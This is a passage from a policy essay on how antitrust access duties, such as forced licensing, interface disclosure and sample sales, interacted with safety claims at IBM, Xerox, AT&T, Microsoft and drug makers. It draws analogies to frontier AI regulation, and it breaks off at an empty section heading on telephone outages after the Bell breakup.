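The order required IBM to share more of its old technology than its new. IBM had to license patents on tabulators and computers, but it had to supply manufacturing know-how only for tabulators and cards, and only for production in the United States. Langlois (2024), in *Memes and Myths of Antitrust*, says that Thomas Watson Jr., who took over IBM that year, regarded the decree as a victory because he thought tabulators were becoming obsolete. IBM could also keep its computer technology from competitors by building components for its own use and not selling them. If forced licensing makes a firm more secretive in this way, the secrecy may slow proliferation, but it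 also gives outsiders less chance to spot faults.

Independent leasing, trading and repair businesses grew up under the decree. When IBM asked the court to end it in the 1990s, the government agreed only to a gradual phase-out, lasting until 2001 for the largest machines. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States Memorandum in Support of Judgment Termination* (1996) explains that customers and competitors had relied on the decree when investing and needed time to adjust. Papers published by the Department also record repairers' fear that IBM would hold back spare parts or make customers buy its repair service to get an operating system licence. In a similar dispute in Europe, the European Commission sought comments in 2011 on IBM's offer to supply mainframe parts and technical information to competing repairers for five years.

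Nobody seems to have measured whether the independents repaired machines as well as IBM did, or whether opening up repair made computers less secure. Before agreeing to phase out the decree, the government interviewed more than 100 customers and dozens of competitors. Its memorandum discusses investments, prices and IBM's remaining market power, but not breakdowns or security. IBM wanted the decree gone and would have had good reason to cite botched repairs, so the omission may mean there was no conspicuous problem, but without failure rates this is only a guess.

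### Did the 1969 suit create the software industry?

In the 1960s the price of an IBM mainframe included software, training and support, so customers had little reason to buy software from anyone else. In December 1968 the computer maker Control Data sued IBM, and IBM announced that it would start to "unbundle", or charge separately for software and services. The Justice Department filed its own suit anyway on 17 January 1969, seeking to break IBM up. In June IBM began to lease 17 programs separately and cut hardware prices by 3%, but it kept operating systems in the hardware price.

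The government's case against IBM came to trial in 1975, and the Justice Department dropped it in January 1982 without a remedy. Anything the case achieved therefore came from the threat of a breakup.

Wu (2020), in *Tech Dominance and the Policeman at the Elbow*, argues that the threat of antitrust action helped to create an independent software industry. IBM's general counsel thought bundling was a glaring violation and that IBM would lose if it had to defend the practice. Two members of IBM's unbundling task force describe the same motive in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Hugh Williams and Burton Grad* (1985). Williams said the main aim was to avoid a Justice Department suit and that IBM would have put off unbundling for another five years if it could. IBM saw nothing to gain from unbundling because it already recovered the cost of software through the price of the hardware.

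Langlois accepts that the threat may have hurried IBM but thinks unbundling was inevitable and already under way. In 1964 IBM had announced the System/360, a family of computers that could all run the same programs. This gave outside programmers a large common market, but it also let competitors sell "plug-compatible" equipment, whose buyers could use IBM's software without paying for it. Charging separately for the software would solve that problem. Langlois quotes Watts Humphrey, a senior IBM engineer, who wrote that management wanted to unbundle for competitive reasons as well as legal ones. Humphrey gave the legal reasons more weight in InformIT's *An Interview with Watts Humphrey, Part 10*. He recalled the lawyers warning that tying products would be automatically illegal if a court judged IBM a monopoly.

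Wu concedes that software might have become a separate product anyway, so the two sides mostly disagree about how much sooner the suit made it happen. Williams's figure of five years is the only one from someone who was present, and it is a guess he made 16 years later. It seems reasonable to conclude that the suit brought unbundling forward by a few years and, while it was pending, discouraged IBM from going back. It did not create the industry from nothing. Showalter and Edelson say they know of no independent American software company at the end of 1968, compared with more than 6,000 in 1980, but they also describe Applied Data Research, which patented a sorting program in 1968 and sued IBM the next year.

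The evidence on software quality is thin and doesn't cover security, but what there is doesn't favour bundling. Before 1969 IBM distributed a free library that included programs written by customers, which it passed on unchanged. Grad remembered that for the smaller machines people almost didn't worry whether a program worked, as long as the catalogue showed a good variety. After unbundling, IBM's lawyers required each priced program to make a profit, which may have given IBM more reason to make it work. Showalter and Edelson add that separate products needed consistent, well-documented interfaces. Good interfaces make faults easier to locate, though a customer with several suppliers may then have to persuade one of them to accept the blame.

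The long lawsuit also affected how people at IBM worked. Wu quotes a journalist's account in which lawyers decided what executives could say in meetings and developers could not buy a competitor's machine to study it. If a frontier AI developer reacted the same way, its staff might find it harder to compare their safeguards with other companies' or to write frankly about the risks of a dominant product. This is speculation, since the IBM accounts are about market share and competitors' products.

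Wu thinks fear of antitrust also helps explain why IBM let Microsoft license the operating system of the 1981 IBM PC to other manufacturers. This allowed a market in compatible computers to develop. Langlois attributes the decision to IBM's structure, and says hardly anyone then expected personal computers to matter so much. The lawsuit may have had some influence on the decision, but the link is much weaker than for unbundling.

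### IBM's interface undertaking in Europe

The European Commission brought its own charges against IBM in December 1980. Vickers (2008), in *A Tale of Two EC Cases*, lists four alleged abuses: bundling basic software, bundling main memory, withholding interface information, and refusing some installation services to users of competitors' processors. Vickers had been a junior economist on IBM's defence team. The case ended in August 1984 with an undertaking and no published decision, so the official record is short.

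IBM promised to release interface information within four months of announcing a new System/370 product, so that competitors could make equipment to attach to it. It also promised to publish details of how its networks connected. IBM's chairman, John Opel, said the company would not have to change much, according to *IBM to help others*, a newspaper report of the time. Dow Jones' *Six European Computer Makers Reach Accord Aimed at Competing With IBM* (1985) reported that IBM had not yet received any requests for further details of its new Sierra machines. The head of the Commission's computer competition division conceded that the undertaking might not be very useful at that stage. IBM still kept the undertaking in place for a decade, ending it in 1994.

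A disclosure duty that few competitors use is unlikely to help competition or harm security much. The four-month period also left IBM a head start, and US courts have protected such head starts. Hovenkamp (2026), in *Antitrust and Anticompetitive Product Design*, describes a 1979 ruling that Kodak did not have to tell competitors about a new camera and film before launching them, because a duty to do so would weaken the incentive to innovate. For a dangerous technology, a delay before disclosure could also leave time for testing, but nothing in the published accounts suggests that the parties in the IBM case intended this.

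### Xerox and its Japanese competitors

Xerox held more than 2,000 patents and a near-monopoly in plain-paper copiers when the FTC sued it in 1972. Xerox settled in 1975 by agreeing to license all its copier patents, in the United States and abroad. ITIF's *US Antitrust as an Anti-Competitiveness Weapon* (2025) calls the settlement "less a negotiation than a shakedown" and points out that Xerox's 1968 profit margin of 11.1% was slightly below the average for US companies.

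Mamrak (2023), in *Antitrust and (Foreign) Innovation*, finds that after Xerox had to license its patents, other copier companies obtained disproportionately more patents in the licensed technologies. The increase came from Japanese companies, which developed smaller desktop copiers and tried a wider range of ideas than before. By contrast, free access to Bell's patents did little for invention in telephone equipment, because Bell still controlled the customers. CRA, the consultancy where Mamrak works, concludes in *How compulsory licensing shaped innovation in the Xerox case* that forced licensing works when patents are the main barrier and other firms are ready to use them.

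Some firms were clearly ready to compete with Xerox before the decree. Canon had launched a plain-paper copier in 1970 using a process that avoided Xerox's patents, and IBM entered the US copier market the same year. Some Japanese companies would probably have kept improving their copiers without the decree, which makes it harder to say how much it added. Mamrak's comparison between technologies accounts for a general boom in Japanese electronics, but not for one specific to small copiers.

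The Xerox order is probably the clearest historical example of an antitrust remedy helping foreign competitors catch up. This hurt one American company commercially and benefited its customers, but the same effect could be a serious problem with a dangerous technology. The wording of the order would then matter. IBM's decree covered know-how only for manufacture in the United States, whereas Xerox had to license its foreign patents too.

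Limiting a remedy to domestic firms may not keep a technology in the country. Langlois describes a 1958 decree that made RCA's patents free to American firms that contributed patents of their own. RCA could no longer earn much from its patents at home, so it licensed them aggressively abroad. By 1960 about 80% of its royalties came from Japan, where as many as 82 firms held licences. Only an export restriction would have stopped RCA from licensing Japanese firms.

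### Unix: software without support

Ken Thompson and Dennis Ritchie began writing the Unix operating system at Bell Labs in 1969. The 1956 decree confined Bell to telecommunications, and AT&T's lawyers concluded that the company should not go into business selling an operating system. It could still license the software. Universities got Unix for little more than the cost of the tape, while companies paid around $20,000. Licensees also got the source code, which they could change, but no support or bug fixes.

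Ritchie and Thompson counted more than 40 Unix installations in 1974 and more than 600 in 1978. Low prices helped Unix spread, and so did the source code, which universities could adapt to their own machines and use for teaching.

AT&T would not repair Unix, so its users did so themselves, and in 1974 they began to meet and exchange fixes. Peter Salus's history *A Quarter Century of UNIX* (1994) includes a story from one of these users, Mike O'Dell, about a tape of some 50 fixes that Thompson had put together. AT&T's lawyers kept delaying its release, until somebody supposedly found a copy on the road outside Bell Labs. When the lawyers heard about it, they phoned licensees and told them to destroy the tape. A legal policy meant to keep AT&T out of the computer business thus also delayed fixes that the company's own engineers had ready.

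Responsibility for Unix became more scattered as universities and companies produced their own versions. In November 1988 a self-copying program, the Morris worm, disabled thousands of computers, mainly by exploiting flaws in the version from the University of California, Berkeley. Programmers at Berkeley and other universities worked out fixes within about a day, but this depended on volunteers who happened to know one another. The US government then paid for a permanent centre at Carnegie Mellon University to coordinate responses to such incidents.

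It would be unfair to blame the decree for the worm, because AT&T had been free to sell and support Unix since 1984 and the flaws were in code that Berkeley had added or changed. VMS, an operating system that a single company sold and supported, also had worms in 1988 and 1989. The decree did contribute, because under it Unix spread for about ten years without anyone being obliged to fix it.

Open-weight AI models also reach many users without any promise of repair, but they are harder for outsiders to fix. A Unix licensee could read the source code and find the faulty line, whereas a model's weights are billions of numbers that are much harder to interpret. The developer cannot make people who have a copy of the weights install a corrected version.

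### Civil nuclear power: licensing and secrecy in one law

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 was meant to spread nuclear technology while also containing it. Until then the US government had kept nearly all nuclear work to itself. The Act let private companies build and own reactors under licence. President Eisenhower worried that the government's few existing contractors would use patents to keep everyone else out, so he asked for a temporary system of compulsory patent licensing.

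Congress set different patent rules for weapons and civilian inventions. Nobody could patent an invention useful solely in atomic weapons, and its inventor had to report it to the Atomic Energy Commission, which could pay compensation. For civilian inventions, the Commission could declare a patent "affected with the public interest" if the invention was of primary importance to nuclear energy. Licensed companies could then use the patent for a reasonable royalty. A company could also apply for a licence to a particular patent if it needed the invention and the owner would not agree to reasonable terms.

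The Act classed as "Restricted Data" all information about weapon design, the production of weapons-usable material, and the use of such material to generate energy. This information was secret from the start, whoever produced it, unless the Commission released it. The Commission could publish what posed no undue risk to national security, and it released a great deal about power reactors from 1955 onwards. Companies could also get permits to see some secret data if their staff passed security checks. Methods of enriching uranium largely stayed secret because they can produce either reactor fuel or material for a bomb.

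Under the nuclear arrangement, as for foreign firms under the Bell decree, the right to use a patent did not include a right to know-how. But the arrangement also had advantages that AI lacks, because governments could control uranium and inspect large plants, whereas someone can copy a model's weights in hours.

The Commission apparently never granted a compulsory patent licence. It had little need to, because it owned many of the important patents from research it had paid for, and it licensed them to American companies for free. Congress extended the provision several times, then let it lapse for patents applied for from September 1979 onward. The existence of the power may have made patent owners more willing to negotiate, but there is no good way to test that.

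The antitrust review in the same Act eventually got more use. It applied only to commercial licences, and until 1970 the Commission licensed power reactors as research facilities. Small city-owned utilities complained that larger companies were shutting them out of nuclear power. Congress responded in 1970 by requiring an antitrust review before a new plant could be built. In the best-known dispute, regulators ordered Alabama Power in 1981 to offer a rural electric cooperative part-ownership of its Farley plant. Other companies had to use their transmission lines to carry electricity for small utilities. Congress ended the reviews for new applications in 2005.

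These orders gave small utilities a share of electricity, transmission and plant ownership, but not reactor designs or bomb-grade material. Every plant still needed a safety licence. The remedy could therefore help competitors without creating more places where something might go wrong. Accident records can help to answer the separate question of how the later restructuring of electricity markets affected safety.

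Nuclear weapons technology did spread after 1954, but mostly by routes other than compulsory licensing. India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a research reactor from Canada, using heavy water from the United States, both of which had been exported for peaceful use. In the 1970s A. Q. Khan stole centrifuge designs while working for a Dutch contractor and took them to Pakistan.

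## Hearings and orders that tested a dominant firm's safety claims

Dominant firms often respond to a proposed access duty by arguing that access would be dangerous. The claim may be true, but the firm has a commercial reason to make it either way. Courts, regulators and legislators have examined such claims closely in three industries. AT&T argued that other companies' equipment would harm the telephone network, Microsoft argued that disclosing how Windows worked would help hackers, and several drug makers argued that selling samples to generic manufacturers would endanger patients.

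### AT&T's duties as a common carrier

US law has treated telephone companies as common carriers since 1910. From 1934, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) enforced AT&T's duty to serve everyone on fair terms.

AT&T had to serve everyone, but it still wrote its own terms. It filed them with the FCC as a tariff, a public schedule of prices and conditions. Tran explains in *The Myth of Hush-A-Phone v. United States* that courts treat an approved tariff as law, not just as a contract. Bell's tariffs banned customers from attaching any equipment the telephone company had not supplied, and some of its contracts had contained such a clause since 1899. The company could cut off a customer who ignored the ban.

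A common-carrier duty can also have an exception for misuse. Under a 1961 law against bookmaking by wire, a carrier must disconnect a line after a law enforcement agency notifies it in writing that a customer is using the line for illegal gambling. The carrier is not liable for damages, and the customer can challenge the disconnection in court. The law thus leaves the judgment about misuse to law enforcement. An AI developer under a similar duty would probably need authority to act before receiving a notice, because a customer could do a lot of harm with a capable model in the meantime.

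### Hush-A-Phone: harm to whom?

The Hush-A-Phone was a cup that snapped onto a telephone's mouthpiece to keep people nearby from overhearing the conversation. Its maker had sold about 125,000 since 1921. Tran reports that about 40,000 were in use in 1950, compared with more than 35 million Bell telephones. Bell told customers and shops that its tariff prohibited the device, and in December 1948 the maker complained to the FCC.

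AT&T claimed only one physical harm from the Hush-A-Phone, that the clumsy attachment would cause people to leave more telephones off the hook. The FCC thought this "largely conjectural". According to History of Computer Communications' *Carterfone, ATT and the FCC 1948-1967*, AT&T also argued that anyone in the country might get a call from a Hush-A-Phone user and have to put up with bad sound. Tests partly supported this. When the speaker pressed the cup to their face for full privacy, the voice the listener heard was somewhat distorted and lost up to 13 decibels. In ordinary use the loss was negligible. The FCC called the loss a "public detriment" and upheld the ban in December 1955, seven years after the complaint.

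A federal appeals court reversed the decision in November 1956. Bazelon (1956), in *Hush-a-phone Corporation and Harry C. Tuttle, Petitioners, v. United States of America*, wrote for the court that the device affected nobody except the two people on the call. A customer could produce the same muffled sound by cupping a hand around the mouthpiece, which AT&T did not object to. The court held that customers may use their telephones in ways that benefit them privately "without being publicly detrimental". In a footnote, Bazelon added that the procedure seemed unfair, because AT&T could sell a device until the FCC stopped it, while a competitor had to wait for the FCC's permission.

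An AI developer's refusal is also easier to justify when the risk falls on other people rather than on the user. A customer who connects a model to a competitor's software has accepted the risk of worse answers, but the victims of a cyberattack have not accepted the risk of being harmed.

On remand, the FCC ordered AT&T to allow any device that did not injure the public, the company's employees or its facilities, or impair the telephone system. AT&T interpreted the order narrowly. Tran says it kept a total ban on electrical connections by customers and allowed other devices only if someone proved them harmless.

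### Carterfone and the protective coupler

Thomas Carter, a Texas inventor, sold about 3,500 Carterfones from 1959 to 1966. The device let someone on a two-way radio talk to someone on a telephone. An operator placed the telephone's handset in a cradle, and the device passed the sound between the two systems without a wired connection. Bell threatened to cut off people who used Carterfones, and Carter brought an antitrust suit. The court asked the FCC to judge Bell's tariff first because the agency had technical expertise.

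AT&T said it could be responsible for the network only if it controlled every part of it. The FCC's decision, *Use of the Carterfone Device in Message Toll Telephone Service* (Johnson, 1968), records the company's fears that outside equipment would divide responsibility for making the system work and that its makers would resist improvements that made their products obsolete. According to Temin's *Did regulation keep pace with technology?*, AT&T also argued that Carter's firm was unstable and that customers would blame the telephone company when his device failed. Bernard Strassburg, who ran the FCC's telephone bureau, wanted AT&T to explain exactly how the network would be damaged.

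The hearing took seven days in April 1967. The examiner found that the Carterfone did no material harm, but he would have kept the general ban because he feared what other devices might do. In June 1968 the Commission struck down the whole ban. Johnson wrote that nobody had shown the examiner's fear to be substantial, and that AT&T had barred the Carterfone without regard to its effect on the network. AT&T could still exclude devices that caused actual harm, and it could propose reasonable technical standards. To address the fear about obsolete equipment, the Commission let AT&T revise those standards if it improved the network. Owners of old devices would then have to rebuild them at their own expense or stop using them.

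AT&T had already set up a committee of engineers to plan for a more open network. They said a badly designed device might dial a wrong number, charge a call to another customer on a shared line, or cut off a call by sending a 2,600-hertz tone. Temin thinks they were expressing a fear of the unknown. AT&T had long connected small independent telephone companies, equipment on military bases, and sound from television studios to its network, apparently without trouble. But these were controlled settings, so they didn't prove that the public could safely attach anything it liked.

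The tone was a real weakness, because Bell's long-distance lines used it to signal that a line was idle, and from the 1960s hobbyists and fraudsters imitated it to make free calls. A ban on attachments did not stop them, since they could play the tone into an ordinary Bell handset. AT&T fixed the problem over the following decades by changing how the network sent its signals.

From January 1969, AT&T let customers connect their own equipment electrically through a protective coupler, a device that screened out harmful signals. AT&T supplied, installed and maintained the coupler, and charged for it. Strassburg later testified that this went well beyond what the Carterfone decision required, according to History of Computer Communications' *Carterfone, Computer Inquiry I and Deregulation 1967-1968*. With the coupler in place, AT&T did not have to examine competitors' designs or police what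 customers attached. But some companies complained to the FCC that the new tariffs still banned customers' own signalling units, even harmless ones.

The charge for couplers caused AT&T lasting trouble because it made competitors' equipment more expensive but not AT&T's own. Temin says the committee apparently didn't consider how this would look in an antitrust case. The committee reasoned that ordinary customers shouldn't pay for other people's experiments. But if couplers protected the whole network, everyone arguably should have shared the cost. The couplers later proved unnecessary, but by then AT&T was already defending them in court.

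### How equipment registration worked

The FCC needed to know whether couplers were necessary. A National Academy of Sciences panel reported in 1970 that uncontrolled connection could cause harm through dangerous voltages, excessive signal strength, poor electrical balance and faulty control signals. It said that either couplers or enforced technical standards, with a way of certifying equipment, would be acceptable protection. AT&T was therefore right about the hazards, but it was wrong to claim that only its own equipment could avoid them.

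In October 1975 the FCC decided that equipment it had registered could connect directly to the telephone network. The FCC's procedures and specifications ran to 112 pages, according to History of Computer Communications' *CPE Certification and Computer Inquiry II*. Appeals by AT&T and state regulators helped delay the programme until 1977. AT&T had to register its own equipment too, under the same standard as its competitors.

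The FCC's rules define harm to the network as any of four things:

- electrical hazards to telephone company workers
- damage to the company's equipment
- malfunction of its billing equipment
- worse service for anyone other than the user and the other party to the call

The FCC's rules set measurable limits for telephone equipment, for example on voltage and signal power. A manufacturer tested its equipment against them, including after drops and electrical surges, and submitted the results to the FCC. If the equipment passed, the manufacturer could sell it to anyone without AT&T's approval. The telephone company could still disconnect a device that was causing harm, but it had to notify the customer, who could complain to the FCC.

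The Carterfone decision and the registration programme opened the market to answering machines, novelty telephones, office switchboards, fax machines and modems, which let computers exchange data over telephone lines. Tran quotes the law professor Jonathan Zittrain, who argued that if AT&T had won, data would have moved over the telephone network only at the company's discretion and pace. Some companies were already making modems for leased lines, so data networks would probably have developed anyway, though more slowly and with AT&T choosing the equipment.

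The best evidence on whether customers' equipment caused harm comes from a dispute in 1973. The association of state regulators and 17 state commissions had studied 1,523 cases of trouble with this equipment and concluded that it had clearly made telephone service worse. Five weeks later, according to History of Computer Communications, the FCC said the data did not show a statistically meaningful difference between customers' equipment and the telephone companies' own. The FCC had the better argument, because a count of faults means little without the fault rate of Bell's equipment for comparison. The regulators had also obtained their data from AT&T, which hoped to reverse Carterfone, and many states feared that local charges would rise if AT&T lost equipment revenue.

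But these cases date from when customers still had to use couplers, so they aren't evidence of whether direct connection was safe. The evidence for the years after 1977 is indirect. Americans plugged in many millions of registered devices, and in 2000 the FCC decided to let an industry body write the technical criteria, which it probably would not have done if those devices had been damaging the network. One of AT&T's predictions came true in a mild form. A customer with a dead telephone now had to find out whether the fault was in the line or the handset, and might have to pay for a repair visit if it was in the handset.

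### Microsoft's disclosure duties and its security exception

In 2001 a federal appeals court held that Microsoft had illegally protected the Windows monopoly. Microsoft had tried to suppress "middleware" (software, such as web browsers, that other programs could run on) because it might have made those programs less dependent on Windows. Microsoft settled with the federal government and nine states that November, but nine other states and the District of Columbia sought a stricter order. In November 2002 Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly largely followed the settlement and rejected much of those states' proposal as too broad (Carlson, 2002, *Judge Goes Easy on Microsoft*).

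The Justice Department's *Third Revised Proposed Final Judgment* set out two disclosure duties for Microsoft. Section III.D required it to publish the Windows interfaces that its own middleware used. Section III.E required it to license, on reasonable and non-discriminatory terms, the communications protocols that let Windows computers exchange data with Microsoft's servers. Other companies would get descriptions of these interfaces and protocols, but not the Windows source code.

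Section III.J contains the security exception, which has three parts:

- Microsoft could withhold parts of an interface, its documentation or a protocol if disclosure "would compromise the security of a particular installation or group of installations" of certain systems. These were anti-piracy, anti-virus, software licensing, digital rights management, encryption and authentication systems. The exception expressly covered keys, authorization tokens and enforcement criteria.
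- Microsoft could withhold anything that a government agency lawfully told it not to disclose.
- Before licensing interfaces or protocols related to security or anti-piracy, Microsoft could require that the licensee have no history of piracy, a reasonable business need and a genuine, viable business. The licensee also had to pay for a third party, approved by Microsoft, to test its program.

Critics said the exception was broader than security required. Kollar-Kotelly replied that it applied only where disclosure would actually compromise security, and that a potential, hypothetical or even likely compromise was not enough. It also protected only particular customers' installations of a product. Her reading was fairly strict, but the critics had a point about the systems the exception listed. Anti-piracy, licensing and digital rights management systems mainly protect the income of software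 and media companies, and a customer's computer may be no less safe if they fail.

### Allchin and Needham on what to withhold

Jim Allchin, who ran Microsoft's Windows business, testified in May 2002 against the dissenting states' proposal, which had no security exception. He said that disclosure could threaten national security because the US armed forces used Windows in Afghanistan and elsewhere. Under questioning, he conceded that Microsoft already planned to withhold at least one protocol and two programming interfaces, according to *Allchin* (Carlson, 2002). The protocol was part of Message Queuing, the Windows component that passes messages between programs. Allchin said it contained a coding mistake that would endanger customers' systems if Microsoft disclosed it. He also expected to withhold interfaces for Windows File Protection, which guards system files against replacement, and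 for anti-piracy and digital rights management.

Roger Needham, the head of Microsoft's research laboratory in Cambridge, England, had a much narrower view of what needed protection. In a deposition in February, he said that Microsoft need only withhold cryptographic keys and their locations to protect Windows. Needham was an expert on authentication and had co-invented a method from which Windows' login system descends. Microsoft dropped him from its witness list the week before Allchin appeared, as eWeek reported. The states still used the deposition to question Allchin, who disagreed with it.

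Needham's answer reflects an old principle of cryptography, that a system should remain secure even if an enemy knows everything about it except the key. In testimony that The Register published, Allchin reasonably objected that digital rights management has to hide keys, and the methods for handling them, in the program. The customer has the program and may be trying to break the protection, so a description of the methods could reveal the key. His argument supports an exemption for digital rights management but not for most of Windows.

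The Message Queuing flaw gave Microsoft a reason to delay disclosing the protocol, but only until the flaw was fixed. CRN's *Allchin Takes the Stand* reported that Microsoft was already fixing it. Secrecy in the meantime would not stop attackers from finding the flaw themselves. Allchin told the court that he did not expect to withhold many protocols.

Microsoft also made a more technical argument. In *Direct Testimony of John K. Bennett, Ph.D., P.E*, written for Microsoft, Bennett explains that an operating system has to check requests from outside programs, for instance to confirm that the program has permission and that the request is valid. A programmer has to know whether the software on the other side of an interface is trusted. An internal interface that Microsoft wrote only for its own trusted code might lack some of these checks, and a hostile program could exploit that. This is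 a much better reason for withholding an interface than Microsoft's appeal to the war in Afghanistan, because engineers can inspect the interface for missing checks.

The states' lawyer pointed out that Microsoft would decide what to withhold and would not have to announce it. The final order partly addressed this by creating a Technical Committee of three software experts, none of whom could have worked for Microsoft or a competitor in the previous year. Microsoft paid for the committee and gave it offices at its headquarters. Members could read the source code and question employees but had to keep what they learned confidential, so outsiders could examine a claimed danger without making the information public. A court used a similar committee in 2025 when it ordered Google to share search data.

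More than five years after the judgment, Microsoft had still not produced the complete and usable protocol documentation that its disclosure duties required. In *New York v. Microsoft*, the court extended parts of the order because the licensing duty had not yet "been given a chance to succeed". A further extension in 2009 kept the order in force until May 2011.

No published account seems to trace a serious attack on Windows to information that Microsoft disclosed under the order. The Blaster worm of August 2003, for example, exploited a programming error that independent researchers had found on their own. In February 2008 Microsoft published more than 30,000 pages of protocol documentation on its website, after years of offering it only under secrecy licences. By then it evidently no longer thought disclosing most protocols was dangerous. But it had six years to fix them first, so the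 2008 release doesn't prove that immediate disclosure in 2002 would have been safe.

### The 2009 undertaking and the CrowdStrike failure

Security software raises a harder problem because it needs deep access to the computer it protects. Much of it runs partly in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where it can monitor the whole system and is hard for malicious software to switch off. But a mistake in the kernel can crash the whole machine, while one in ordinary software usually crashes only that program.

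In 2006 Microsoft began to block other companies' programs from altering the kernel in 64-bit versions of Windows Vista. The security firms Symantec and McAfee complained, and the European Commission warned Microsoft not to shut out competitors. Microsoft kept the block and agreed to provide documented interfaces for security products to use instead.

In December 2009, when the Commission closed a separate case about web browsers, Microsoft published an undertaking on interoperability. Microsoft promised to document the Windows interfaces used by its own security products and make them available to competing ones. The Commission welcomed the undertaking but described it as informal, unlike the binding commitments on browsers.

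On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update to Falcon, its security product, which ran in the Windows kernel. The update was a data file that Falcon used to detect threats. It made Falcon look for 21 inputs when only 20 were supplied, so Falcon read memory it should not have and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many computers crashed again each time they started, and someone had to repair them by hand. Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million machines, less than 1% of all Windows computers, including some at hospitals, banks and airlines. Delta Air Lines alone cancelled about 7,000 flights.

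A Microsoft spokesman told the *Wall Street Journal* that the company's understanding with the Commission legally prevented it from walling off Windows as Apple does its operating system. A Commission spokeswoman replied that Microsoft was free to adapt its security to meet threats, as long as it complied with competition law. She added that Microsoft had never raised a security concern with the Commission about the undertaking, before or after the failure.

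The text of the undertaking supports the Commission. It required equal treatment but did not oblige Microsoft to open the kernel as such. Competitors were entitled to the same kernel interfaces as Microsoft's own security product while that product used them. Microsoft could have built a safer interface outside the kernel and moved its own product there too. Apple had offered such an interface on its computers since 2019.

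Microsoft's complaint still had some basis. Rebuilding its own product would have been expensive, and closing the kernel to competitors before doing so would have invited another antitrust case. The undertaking may therefore have delayed the change, but if it had been the main obstacle, Microsoft would probably have asked the Commission to revise it at some point in 15 years.

The access also came with too few conditions. Microsoft tested and signed the part of CrowdStrike's Falcon software that ran in the kernel, but not the data files that CrowdStrike sent to Falcon several times a day. CrowdStrike sent the faulty file to all its customers at once. A trial on a small group would have revealed the problem within minutes. A company can require everyone with access, including itself, to test updates and release them gradually, without excluding any competitor.

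Microsoft has since moved in this direction. In 2025 it began requiring the security companies in its partner programme to release updates gradually and monitor them. It also introduced a tool that can remotely repair computers that fail to start. In July 2025 it began giving some of those companies a preview of a system that lets security products run outside the kernel. These changes suggest that an access duty was compatible with a more reliable Windows, though Microsoft and its partners did the work only after a disaster persuaded them to.

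### Tracleer: refusing to sell samples

Actelion's drug Tracleer (bosentan) treats high blood pressure in the arteries of the lungs. It can cause serious birth defects and damage the liver. In clinical trials, about 11% of patients had markedly raised liver enzymes, a warning sign of injury. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) therefore allowed Actelion to sell it only through a restricted programme that required pregnancy tests, monthly liver tests and certified pharmacies.

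A company that wants to sell a generic drug has to show that the generic acts in the body like the original. The test usually takes a few thousand doses of the original, which the company would normally buy from a wholesaler. The restricted programme made that impossible, and Actelion refused to sell samples to several generic manufacturers. In 2012 Actelion asked a federal court in New Jersey to declare that it had no duty to supply them. This was a serious argument because US antitrust law rarely punishes a refusal to deal, meaning a firm's decision not to supply a rival.

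The generic companies replied that Actelion was using a safety programme to extend its monopoly. A 2007 law prohibited companies from using such programmes to block or delay generic approval, but it gave generic manufacturers no practical way to compel a sale. The FTC told the court that a refusal like Actelion's could violate antitrust law. In 2013 the judge allowed the generic companies' claims to proceed, and the parties settled the next year, so no court decided whether selling the samples would have been dangerous. Tracleer's main patent expired in 2015, but the first generic versions did not reach the US market until 2019.

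Selling samples was much less dangerous than selling the drug generally, because a generic manufacturer gives the doses to a few dozen carefully selected volunteers under doctors' supervision. The FDA could check the plan for such a study, and from 2014 it offered a formal procedure for confirming that the plan was as safe as the restricted programme, but it could not force any company to sell samples. In a similar dispute over thalidomide, notorious for causing birth defects, the FDA found the generic manufacturer Mylan's safety plan acceptable in 2007. The drug's maker, Celgene, still did not supply Mylan, and eventually paid $62 million to settle Mylan's antitrust suit.

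Some companies restricted distribution without any safety programme. The best-known was Martin Shkreli's company, Turing Pharmaceuticals, which raised the price of the infection drug Daraprim to $750 a pill in 2015 and used resale restrictions to keep samples from generic manufacturers. In 2022 a federal court found that the restrictions violated antitrust law. Because a company can have purely commercial reasons to withhold samples, the real hazards of Actelion's and Celgene's drugs do not prove that those companies refused samples for safety reasons.

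Under the CREATES Act, which Congress passed in December 2019, the original maker of a drug normally has 31 days from a request to sell a generic manufacturer enough samples on commercially reasonable terms. If it does not, the generic manufacturer can sue. For a drug with a restricted programme, the generic manufacturer must first get FDA authorization. If it plans to test the drug on people, it must submit protocols and consent documents with protections comparable to the original programme's. The FDA has 120 days to act on an adequate request for authorization. A court can order the sale and impose a penalty of up to the revenue the original maker earned from the drug during the violation.

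The Act also protects the original maker from liability if the generic manufacturer fails to follow proper safeguards. A company may honestly fear that it will be sued, or that its drug's reputation will suffer, if someone else mishandles the samples. The liability protection leaves it with one less safety reason to refuse. Lawsuits under the Act appear to have been rare, perhaps because companies now supply samples without resisting. But the Act followed years of pressure from the FDA and private antitrust suits, so its effect is hard to isolate.

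### Distinguishing real dangers from pretexts

In all three industries, the better safety claims described a mechanism that others could check. An engineer can measure a dangerous voltage, and a doctor can test a patient's liver. The weakest claims were general appeals to responsibility or national security, which would justify refusing almost any access. Even well-supported dangers seldom justified refusing access completely. A standard could control AT&T's hazards, and a supervised study could manage Tracleer's.

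A regulator can also check whether the firm applied the safety rule to itself. AT&T's own equipment needed no coupler, and Microsoft kept its own security software in the kernel. A firm may have good reason to trust its own products more, since it knows how it tested them, but a regulator should be suspicious if the firm refuses to let competitors take the same test.

An outside decision-maker was necessary but not always reliable. The FCC accepted AT&T's argument about the Hush-A-Phone in 1955, and state regulators were still defending the company in 1973. Delay usually helped the incumbent, which kept its market while the case continued. The CREATES Act handles delay better by setting deadlines, although a regulator needs enough expert staff to meet them safely.

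For frontier AI, a regulator could verify some claims in a similar way, for instance by testing whether a model helps users attack computer networks. Setting a limit would be harder, because there is no agreed equivalent of a safe voltage for a general-purpose model. The regulator would also have to consider whether a mistake could be undone. A telephone company can unplug a harmful device, but a developer cannot recall released weights. The regulator should therefore take a claim that releasing weights is dangerous more seriously than the same claim about API access, even when the evidence for both is equally uncertain.

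## Outage records: telephone reliability after the Bell breakup

During the dispute over the 1984 breakup of the Bell System, the Department of Defense predicted that the telephone network would become less dependable, especially in an emergency, once no single company ran it from end to end. Congress's auditors and the FCC later collected records of telephone failures, and engineers traced the causes of the largest ones. There seems to be no comparable count of outages from before 1984, so these records are better evidence of why calls failed than of whether the breakup made failures more common.

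### What the Defense Department predicted

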